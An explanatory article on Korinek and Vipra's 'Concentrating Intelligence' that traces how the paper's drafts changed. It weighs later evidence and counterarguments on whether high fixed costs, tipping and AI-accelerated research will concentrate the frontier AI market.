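# Korinek and Vipra's "Concentrating Intelligence": why the market for frontier AI may concentrate

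## The paper and how its argument changed

The economist Anton Korinek and the technology-policy researcher Jai Vipra published *Concentrating intelligence* in the journal *Economic Policy* in January 2025. They ask whether the market for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models will stay competitive or end up with one or a few companies, and what governments should do. They found strong competition among the leading developers at the time of writing, but also found that the costs of building such models favour large producers and may later leave the market with very few companies or only one. Because this forecast is conditional, strong competition in 2024 or since does not refute it, and testing it means checking whether the conditions they named are coming about.

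### Terms

The products in this market are foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses, from drafting letters to checking computer code. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Pre-training, the costly first stage of training, produces the foundation model. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use. Both need computing power, or "compute". Most leading developers keep their models on servers they control and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. Korinek and Vipra call these "open source".

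A product has economies of scale if its average cost falls as one company makes more of it. There are economies of scope if one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. When these advantages are strong enough, the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it at lower total cost than two or more could. In a town's water supply, for example, laying pipes under every street costs a lot, but connecting one more house costs little. A second water company would have to dig up the same streets to sell the same water. The word "natural" describes the costs and does not imply that the monopoly is good for customers.

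Prices can stay low even in a market with few sellers. A market is contestable if newcomers can enter it easily enough to restrain the companies already there. Even two sellers may compete hard. In Bertrand competition, companies with closely similar products undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of producing one more unit. This benefits buyers but makes it hard for a seller to recover a large fixed cost such as pre-training.

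### The authors and their ties

Korinek is a professor in the economics department and the Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia, and worked on financial crises before turning to AI. Vipra wrote the early versions as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent research organisation, and had moved to Cornell University by November 2024. The fellowship supported Vipra's work on the paper. Korinek had a grant from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a research body in New York.

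The Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank that published the first draft, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. It disclosed this on the draft's opening pages and said that donations had not influenced the findings. Vipra and Korinek declared that they had no funding from any company with an interest in the article and were not officers or directors of one.

Korinek's closest tie to the industry came after publication. In June 2025 Anthropic appointed Korinek to its Economic Advisory Council, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Economics Professor Named to TIME’s List of Most Influential People*. Anthropic develops the Claude models and was among the four top-ranked developers in the paper's 2024 snapshot. UVA Darden (2025) reported that Korinek saw the work partly as a way to inform decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are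 creating". In March 2026 Anthropic announced that Korinek was joining its economic research team, on leave from the university. By September Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, described Korinek as leading research at the company. These roles could not have influenced the paper, which Korinek and Vipra finished in 2024, but they are relevant to anything Korinek has written since about competition between AI developers.

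The paper predates the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI), which Korinek directs at the University of Virginia, so it was not a product of that initiative. Korinek launched EconTAI in August 2025 (Sablik 2025, *Anton Korinek*), seven months after the paper came out.

### From one leader to sixteen labs

Five public versions of the paper appeared in sixteen months, and the market changed so quickly that each described a different one.

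The Brookings draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, came out in September 2023, half a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader, with Google DeepMind's PaLM 2 close in capability. They expected the market for the most capable models to have "a tendency towards natural monopoly", because training those models cost so much and serving another customer cost so little. But they noted that the potential market was so large that it might support more than one provider. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, because these need less compute and less scarce expertise, and several open-weight models were already free.

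Part of the draft was a reply to a memo by a Google engineer that leaked in May 2023. The engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had lasting protection against rivals, because small models trained on the outputs of large ones could nearly match their quality. Vipra and Korinek cited research showing that these imitations did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals. Over the following year the leaders lost much of their lead, which the engineer had foreseen better than Vipra and Korinek had in the draft. But the companies that reached the top were well-funded developers training large models themselves, which fits the draft's point about cost.

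In April 2024 the authors presented a revised version in Brussels to Economic Policy's panel, where economists discuss papers before publication. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, now saw two leaders. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving across 57 tasks, GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra 90.0. The next model, from the French company Mistral, scored 81.2. The authors thought the price rivalry between the two leaders was close to Bertrand competition and wrote that, if it lasted, there would be little reason to worry about concentration. But they concluded that, "if left unchecked", the market was heading for one or a few dominant firms. The journal's own summary, *AI monopolies*, emphasized this conclusion and warned that the market "may become extremely concentrated".

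The working paper that INET issued in October 2024 had the present title and a very different count. In it, Korinek and Vipra (2024) found 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. A month later they counted 16 labs in a further revision (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation through which economists circulate working papers before publication.

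The authors had in the meantime changed their measure of performance from MMLU to a public leaderboard. They reported that the top models' scores had bunched together on MMLU as well, so the change of measure does not explain the new result.

### The market in November 2024

On the leaderboard, run by a group called LMSYS, a user types a request, two models answer it, and the user picks the answer they prefer. The site turns many such choices into scores with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. The table shows the best models of the top four developers on 4 November 2024. The last column is calculated from the scores with the Elo formula.

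| Developer | Model | Score | Chance that ChatGPT-4o wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | 1340 | |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1303 | 55.3% |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 1290 | 57.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1286 | 57.7% |

Only the difference between two scores carries meaning. If model A leads model B by Δ points, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

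ChatGPT-4o led second-placed Gemini by 37 points, which means users would have preferred its answer in about 55% of comparisons (1/(1 + 10^(−37/400)) ≈ 0.55). An economist would call these products close substitutes, at least for the everyday requests on which users vote. The scores might not reflect a gap in difficult technical work, where few users can judge the answers.

The 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, which scored 1186. That is 154 points below OpenAI's later ChatGPT-4o, and by the same formula a model that far behind loses about 71% of comparisons. The count therefore shows how fast other labs could reach the level of early 2023. The group near the frontier was smaller. It consisted of the four developers in the table, with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 a little further back at 1267 and some Chinese labs close by.

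There were other signs of rivalry beyond the leaderboard. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. Many observers thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as proof that the market was contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", though very few people or companies can spend that much.

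The sales figures were very different. Korinek and Vipra used a market-research estimate that products based on OpenAI's models took 69% of worldwide spending on generative AI in 2023, with 39% going to OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, and 30% to Microsoft's. Google DeepMind had 7%. The whole market was worth only about $3 billion.

Some of the contrast arises because the spending figures describe 2023, when GPT-4 still had a clear technical lead, while the scores describe late 2024. But models of similar quality can still have unequal sales. A customer who already pays for one good chatbot gains little by switching to another that is about as good, and a flat monthly fee discourages paying for two. Sales also depend on distribution, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into office software that companies already used. Spending figures leave out free products, so Meta's Llama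 had no share however many people ran it.

How much the 69% should worry a competition authority depends on which of these explanations matters most. If customers could easily leave but have no reason to, the leader has little power to raise prices. If habit and bundled software keep them from leaving, rivals of equal quality offer less protection than the leaderboard suggests. Korinek and Vipra leaned towards the second view, writing that user inertia makes it "vastly more difficult" for a competitor to win customers away.

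The 2024 ranking is out of date, and the field has kept growing. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) counts 9 developers working on language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Like the figure of 16 labs, these totals cover far more than the frontier. The OECD's more relevant finding is that technological leadership in model capabilities "has been repeatedly contested".

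### What the authors added and dropped

The new evidence on competition made Korinek and Vipra's case harder to make. In 2023 they could point to a leader, but by the autumn of 2024 they had to explain how a crowded market might still become concentrated. The largest addition to the paper explains this through market tipping, in which one company or very few come to dominate a contested market. They thought AI might tip as many digital platforms had.

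One route to tipping was the data feedback loop, in which use of a product yields data that improves it and attracts more use. The 2023 draft had already mentioned this as a minor effect. Another was what they called the intelligence feedback loop, in which a better model helps its developer build the next one faster. This idea was a short passage on self-improving models in 2023 and a footnote in April 2024, but by November it had become one of the main ways a leader might extend its lead.

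The warning about power also dates from the autumn of 2024. Korinek and Vipra argued that if a company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any cognitive task that humans can, concentration would bring "an unprecedented accumulation of power by the entities controlling AGI systems". They made this point in the introduction of the October version and put it in the abstract in November. In every version, they express concern about vertical integration, the joining of stages of production such as chips, cloud computing, models and applications under one owner or contract.

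In 2023 Vipra and Korinek had considered breaking up AI companies as a last resort, as the US government had broken up the telephone company AT&T. They had also discussed caps on prices or revenue, and licences to operate. By April 2024 they had dropped all three, which were their boldest remedies. They still saw two developers far ahead of the rest at that point, so the later rush of competitors cannot be the reason. In the April version they already thanked the journal's editors and two referees, whose comments may have had more to do with the change. The comparison with public utilities survived mainly as the idea of equal access for customers.

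In the November text, Korinek and Vipra also cut parts of the risk analysis, including passages on lobbying and on the damage that one faulty model could do across many industries. They removed the argument that concentration could itself endanger safety by giving a dominant company the resources to build more powerful models sooner. They kept the opposite argument, that competition tempts developers to neglect safety, so the discussion became more one-sided.

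The abstract used the phrase "natural monopoly" in 2023, replaced it with "concentration" in the three versions of 2024, and restored it in the journal version, where Korinek and Vipra wrote of a tendency towards "greater market concentration and natural monopolies in the future". The journal abstract also calls tipping and vertical integration "additional" concerns, which makes natural monopoly a concern in its own right. The idea remained part of the argument throughout, and the body of the November version still described rising investment costs as "a growing force towards natural monopoly". However, Korinek and Vipra became less confident about it. In 2023 they wrote that the most capable models "will have" this tendency, and in 2025 that economies of scale and scope "may create" it.

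## Why high fixed costs favour a few developers

Korinek and Vipra's forecast of concentration starts from three costs of making and running a model. Pre-training is a large fixed cost that stays the same however many people use the model, while inference is a variable cost. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as health advice, is a second, much smaller fixed cost, which covers extra training, specialised data and the wages of people who label examples.

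### One developer or several

Let F be the fixed cost of keeping a model at the frontier for a year, c the cost of serving one more request, and q the number of requests. A developer's total cost is

C(q) = F + cq,

and its average cost per request is

C(q)/q = F/q + c.

The first term shrinks as sales grow. If F is $10 billion and c is one cent, a developer that serves a trillion requests has an average cost of two cents per request, and one that serves ten trillion has an average cost of 1.1 cents. The smaller developer is at a disadvantage even if its model is just as good.

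If N identical developers divide the same q requests among themselves, each pays F and together they spend NF + cq, which is (N − 1)F more than one developer would spend. Economies of scope work the same way. A company that uses one model for k products pays F once, while k separate companies would pay it k times.

The extra cost exists for any F above zero, and the formula fits most software, so it does not by itself tell us how many companies will survive. Price competition forces companies out. Once Bertrand competition has pushed the price down to c, revenue covers only inference, and each developer loses F every year. Investors may cover the loss for a while, hoping their company will outlast its rivals. In the purest case only one company can remain, because even two would push the price down to c. Real models have different strengths, and scarce computing power prevents any one developer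 from serving everybody, so several companies can charge more than c at once.

### How many can survive

The following illustration does not come from Korinek and Vipra. Let M be all developers' combined yearly revenue minus their inference costs. If N developers share M equally, each receives M/N and stays only if that covers its fixed cost, F. The market therefore has room for M/F developers, rounded down. The table starts with M at $60 billion and F at $10 billion, and F triples every year.

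| Year | F ($bn) | M if it doubles yearly ($bn) | Survivors | M if it triples yearly ($bn) | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| 1 | 30 | 120 | 4 | 180 | 6 |
| 2 | 90 | 240 | 2 | 540 | 6 |
| 3 | 270 | 480 | 1 | 1,620 | 6 |

M/F is an upper limit, because more sellers usually means lower prices and so a smaller M. The doubling case also cannot last long. By year five F would be $2,430 billion and M only $1,920 billion, so not even a monopolist could pay for the next model. Korinek and Vipra similarly argue that no sector can outgrow the whole economy for ever, so they expect the growth of training costs to slow eventually.

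The market could shrink to one company or keep six, depending on which of the two amounts grows faster. Korinek and Vipra leave that question open.

### Compute, data and talent

Compute is the largest input. AI researchers have found "scaling laws" that let developers predict how much a model will improve when trained with more compute, which makes a huge investment less risky. Korinek and Vipra report that leading labs raised the compute used for frontier models 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, while spending on it rose 3.09-fold a year. The difference implies that the price of a given amount of compute fell by about a quarter each year.

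Korinek and Vipra also wrote that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, though their own figures imply a slightly later date. Training Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated $130 million of compute in 2023. If that cost grew 3.09-fold a year, it would reach about $350 billion in 2030 and pass $1 trillion in 2031. The projection is sensitive to the growth rate. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would be about $60 billion in 2030 and would pass $1 trillion in 2034.

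Chip supply may slow the trend as well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than that only if training uses a larger share of all chips. That share could still grow at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute, for research, training and inference together, at 10% to 15%.

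The chip market is far more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia made 98% of sales of data-centre graphics processors. Such a dominant supplier can charge high prices, which raise F for every developer. Established labs can borrow more easily. Epoch AI found that lenders will finance compute against a lab's promise of long-term payments if a large supplier shares the risk. A newcomer without such a partner has less to offer a lender.

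Large companies also have an advantage in data. Korinek and Vipra expected high-quality public text to run out soon, which would make private stores of data such as Google's videos and emails or Meta's social networks more valuable. Publishers were also blocking the crawlers that collect text for training, so a newcomer must buy text that earlier developers collected for free. By one count that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers.

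Developers can get around this barrier with synthetic data, which models generate themselves. A developer can have a model write and check millions of worked problems, paying for compute instead of data. This helps a newcomer that has money but no archive of data, though it makes compute even more important.

Talent also concentrates at developers with a lot of compute. Frontier researchers prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious experiments and with other strong researchers. They are also worth more to a large developer, because a method that cuts training compute by a tenth saves $1 billion on a $10 billion budget but only $10 million on a $100 million one. Higher pay does not quickly produce more of these researchers, since they need years of training, so new companies have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Universities also lose researchers to industry, which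 leaves fewer people to teach the next generation. Korinek and Vipra cite a rise in the share of AI PhDs going into industry from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Even so, staff cost less than compute at the two developers for which Epoch AI could separate these costs, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. In 2025, research compute made up 45% of MiniMax's spending and staff 15%, while at Z.ai the shares were 59% and 23%.

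### Revenue against cost in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the largest developers' sales did not cover their costs. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked audited accounts summarised by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of about $4.6 billion, Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

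The best evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for a planned share offering. The quarterly figures below come from the research firm Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*, which also covers an amendment of 2 November, and from two reports on the original filing, Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The first-quarter compute figures are calculated from the totals. The margin excludes share-based pay and charitable contributions.

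| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months was 13 times that of a year earlier, and its spending on compute was 4.3 times. Korinek and Vipra had left open which would grow faster, and at Anthropic it was revenue over this period. In the third quarter, however, compute spending rose by more than three-quarters and revenue by 47%. Anthropic said compute spending rose mainly because it had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. One quarter at one developer does not establish a trend, and Anthropic's revenue growth may partly have been taken from rivals, which would leave M for the whole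 market unchanged.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor guide to its fixed costs because $72.4 billion of it, according to Nolan, was an accounting charge for the higher value of notes the company had issued to investors. The operating loss was $693 million.

### Agents and the cost of inference

The argument from scale depends on inference being cheap compared with the fixed cost F. This is less certain for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, because one task may require hundreds of calls to the model. Korinek and Vipra asked how many inferences an hour it would take to replace a human worker, and how much those inferences would cost.

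Average cost exceeds the inference cost per unit, c, by the fraction F/(cq), which is the fixed cost divided by the total inference bill. If F is four times that bill, average cost is 5c, and a rival with half the sales has an average cost of 9c. If F is only a fifth of the bill, the average costs are 1.2c and 1.4c, a difference the smaller company can easily absorb. Heavy use of agents could therefore remove much of the advantage of size by raising the inference bill relative to the fixed cost.

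It had not done so at Anthropic by mid-2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, up 135%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, against roughly 88 cents a year earlier. Research and development cost $9.74 billion, four times as much, according to R&D World. Company accounts do not divide costs exactly as the formula does, but the gap between these two costs is wide. Anthropic was also charging far more than the cost of inference, which suggests that the near-Bertrand pricing of 2024 no longer described its business.

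Falling computing prices explain part of this. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Agents use up some of that saving by doing more work.

Long contracts also make the cost of inference more like a fixed cost. Tully puts Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts at $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that. According to Sacra, its total commitments had reached $895 billion by early November. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. But most of its customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice. If demand fell, a developer with idle, prepaid capacity would gain from selling it at almost any price. Price wars begin this way, and a company with small reserves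 would fail first.

### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject this line of argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), published in *Headnotes*, the online companion to the *Minnesota Law Review*. They accept that training is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but point to three features of the industry that they think prevent monopoly.

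The first is fast following, in which a company waits and then matches the best model for much less than it originally cost to train. One reason this is possible is that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given capability every eight months, according to an estimate Korinek and Vipra cite. They write that railways would not have been much of a monopoly either if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Another reason is that each further gain in capability takes a disproportionate increase in compute, so a slightly weaker model is much cheaper to train. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in late 2024 reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million.

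The second feature is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developer reinforces whatever led to the right ones. Progress then depends much more on well-designed problems and practice environments than on a large user base and the data feedback loop that might come with it.

Third, Korinek and Vipra consider whether concentration does harm. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that innovation is strongest where companies face real competition but can still profit from success. A market with a few frontier developers and close followers may be near that ideal.

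They add that the fixed cost, F, is small relative to the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion for a year's inference with the more than $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. Products also differ, so some customers will pay for two. In 2017 Google had the money, the computing power and the key invention behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% of it as profit.

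The comparison with GPT-5 is the weakest part of this case, because it includes only one training run in the fixed cost. Epoch AI found that final training runs were less than half of research compute at each of three developers it examined. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, compared with the $6 billion used in the comparison. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses mostly to investment in research and growth. But by their own account of fast following, a developer that stopped investing would lose its lead within months. This investment is therefore a recurring expense that should be included in the fixed cost, F.

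Fast following also costs more than DeepSeek's figure suggests. If costs halve every eight months, a company that waits six months still pays 59% of the original price. Accepting a weaker model saves more. If, for illustration, doubling performance takes 1,000 times the compute, a model with 90% of the performance needs about 35% of the compute. Together, the two savings cut the follower's bill to about a fifth of the leader's, not counting failed experiments. Critics likewise objected that DeepSeek's $5 million figure leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had such costs too, and that others can now copy the method.

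A follower must still earn back what it spends, and it may never be able to charge frontier prices. If it releases open weights, any cloud company can sell access to the same model, which pushes the price towards c. By Epoch AI's figures, two followers have spent far more than they earned. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million, and Z.ai spent $312 million in six months on revenue of $27 million. Both companies are young and may still become profitable. Others can afford to give models away indefinitely, as Meta did with Llama while it earned its money from advertising. Competition from followers therefore depends partly on backers who do not need to profit from the model itself.

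Companies that imitate frontier models cheaply can even reduce the number of companies at the frontier. They shorten the time in which the developer of the most capable model can charge a high price for it, without lowering the cost of building it. In the earlier illustration, if imitation cut M from $60 billion to $30 billion while F stayed at $10 billion, there would be room for three frontier developers instead of six. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect low prices than to expect many companies at the frontier.

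### Open-weight models as a price ceiling

The economist Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argue that frontier developers could not raise prices far without losing customers to open-weight models, because switching models is a small technical change for a business customer. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. In May 2026, a million tokens of output cost $1.15 from MiniMax's M2.5 and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

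That 22-fold difference supports their argument less well than they suggest. A buyer will pay at most the open-weight price plus whatever the better model's advantage is worth to them. For routine summaries that advantage may be worth almost nothing, so the buyer will pay little more than the open-weight price. For a programming agent whose mistakes take an engineer a day to fix, it may be worth a great deal. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most work is like the routine summaries, because organisations' own procedures, rather than the model's intelligence, usually hold them back.

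Evidence from the following months is mixed. By November, according to Sacra, Anthropic charged $20 for its Opus 5.5 model and $50 for the more capable Fable 5.1, so it could still charge more for its best model. But Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 5% of second-quarter sales. Some customers also have their own alternative. The coding tool Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

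Even a profitable developer may not keep its profits. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the labs to put every dollar into the next training run, because any lab that stopped would soon be overtaken. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer won a Nobel prize for the invention in 1979, but the company had put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

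## How one company could pull ahead or control the supply chain

High fixed costs limit how many frontier developers a market can support, but they do not determine which developers survive or whether a leader can keep its position. Korinek and Vipra describe two other ways a competitive market could become concentrated. One developer could gain an advantage that reinforces itself until that developer dominates the market. Or a company that is already powerful in chips, cloud computing or office software could use vertical integration to extend that power to models.

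### Tipping and the example of digital platforms

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. In each market, rivals followed the first mover in the hope of monopoly profits, and all the companies lost money for years. When the losses became too large to bear, most dropped out, and the one or few that survived began to earn those profits. A crowded, loss-making market can therefore be an early stage of tipping, although a market that stays competitive may look the same at first.

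A few AI companies gave up their independence early. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought rising investment costs played a significant part in these deals.

Platforms also had strong network effects, meaning that each new user made the service more valuable to the others. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. This could change if chatbots become platforms. In the year after November 2023, OpenAI's customers built more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT, some linked to commercial services such as travel planning. If such add-ons become important, developers will build them for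 the chatbots with the most users, and the add-ons will then attract more users to those chatbots.

### When more data helps the leader

In the data feedback loop, a developer learns where its model fails from users' requests and corrections. Korinek and Vipra think this feedback matters but is not the main source of improvement in foundation models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that data can favour the company that is behind if the returns to additional data fall quickly enough.

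Falling returns alone are not enough, because a leader with more users also collects more new data. In this example, which is not Gans's, a leader has 100 million useful conversations, a follower has 10 million, and each adds 10% in a month. The table shows how much quality each gains under three possible relationships between quality and D, the amount of data in millions of conversations.

| Quality | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Gap |
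|---|---|---|---|
| √D | 0.49 | 0.15 | widens |
| log₁₀ D | 0.04 | 0.04 | stays the same |
| 100 − 100/D | 0.09 | 0.91 | narrows |

Returns fall in all three cases, but the follower catches up only when quality levels off. Quality may level off for routine requests, which every good model already handles well.

Training on live feedback could make a large user base more valuable. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open-weight developers by using reinforcement learning to train directly on what users do. Open-weight developers get less of this feedback because many people run the models on their own computers or through other companies.

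### Do customers switch?

In INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek attributes user inertia to the money and effort it takes to switch, including the effort of learning a new system. The OECD adds that agents may make switching harder for businesses, because companies connect agents deeply to their computer systems and then have to secure those connections.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It analyses daily usage from January 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models. The ten most used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. The leading company also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by mid-year, and xAI led for a time after releasing a popular coding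 model in August.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers in the wider market switch models. The service exists to make switching simple, many of its customers are start-ups, and programming makes up almost half of its recent usage. Demirer and colleagues warn that its market shares do not represent those worldwide. Three of the four authors also work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.

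Customers appear more loyal in their data on individual firms, which come from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The share of firms using several models rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still relied on one model for more than 90% of their usage. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so even a firm using several models may have had only one supplier. On OpenRouter, too, Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly replaced older Sonnet models, so many customers apparently upgrade within a model family without considering others.

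The OECD places a developer at the "economic frontier" if one of its models offers the best performance available at its price. The number of such developers rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stay at this frontier for only a few months. Cheap, less advanced models can qualify, so the eight developers do not necessarily all compete at the highest level of capability.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. OpenAI's early lead in customers evidently did not stop Anthropic from growing faster. But in a market expanding this quickly, a rival can grow by winning new customers, without persuading anyone to leave the leader.

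### The intelligence feedback loop

A lab with a better model than its rivals can use it for its own research before anyone else has access. The model writes code and runs experiments, so the lab's researchers can test more ideas in the same time. The next model arrives sooner and speeds up work on the one after it. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could let a leader keep extending its lead, provided that progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human input and leave its developer with a monopoly.

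A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, shows what that condition means. Let A be the capability of a lab's best model, and let its growth rate be

(1/A) × dA/dt = cA^r.

Here c sets the general pace of progress. The exponent r combines two opposing effects: better models speed up research, but each further improvement is harder to find. In the table, the leader's capability is 2, the follower's is 1, and c is 50% a year.

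| r | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 50% | widens |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | stays constant |
| −0.5 | 35% | 50% | shrinks |

AI can therefore speed up research without helping the leading company pull away from its rivals. If r is below zero, better models still help, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

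Measuring the follower's lag in months can be misleading. In the formula, both labs follow the same path, so the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the leader, whatever the value of r. But if r is above zero, growth speeds up, so a constant three-month lag means a growing difference in capability.

A follower can narrow the gap in ways the formula leaves out. It can copy published methods, train on the leader's outputs, hire the leader's researchers, or use the leader's model for its own research once that model is on sale. But more compute can preserve the leader's advantage, because a lab that can run more experiments has a higher c. If r is −0.5 and the leader's c is 20% higher than the follower's, that advantage settles at 44%.

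### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the researchers who used coding agents most had bills of $23,000 a day. With bills that high, a lab with little money cannot use coding agents for research as intensively as a rich one.

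METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks that people have also attempted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It found that the length of task a model completes half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. Models did much worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to decide which research is worth doing, their judgement limits how fast the loop can run.

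METR staff also spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data at Anthropic, a leading lab, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

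Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

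### Is one lab pulling away?

METR's result compares Anthropic with its own past, but whether Anthropic is pulling away depends on how fast its rivals are improving. A lab whose yearly progress rises from 10 points to 19 has nearly doubled its pace, but it is still losing ground to one that has gone from 20 to 28.

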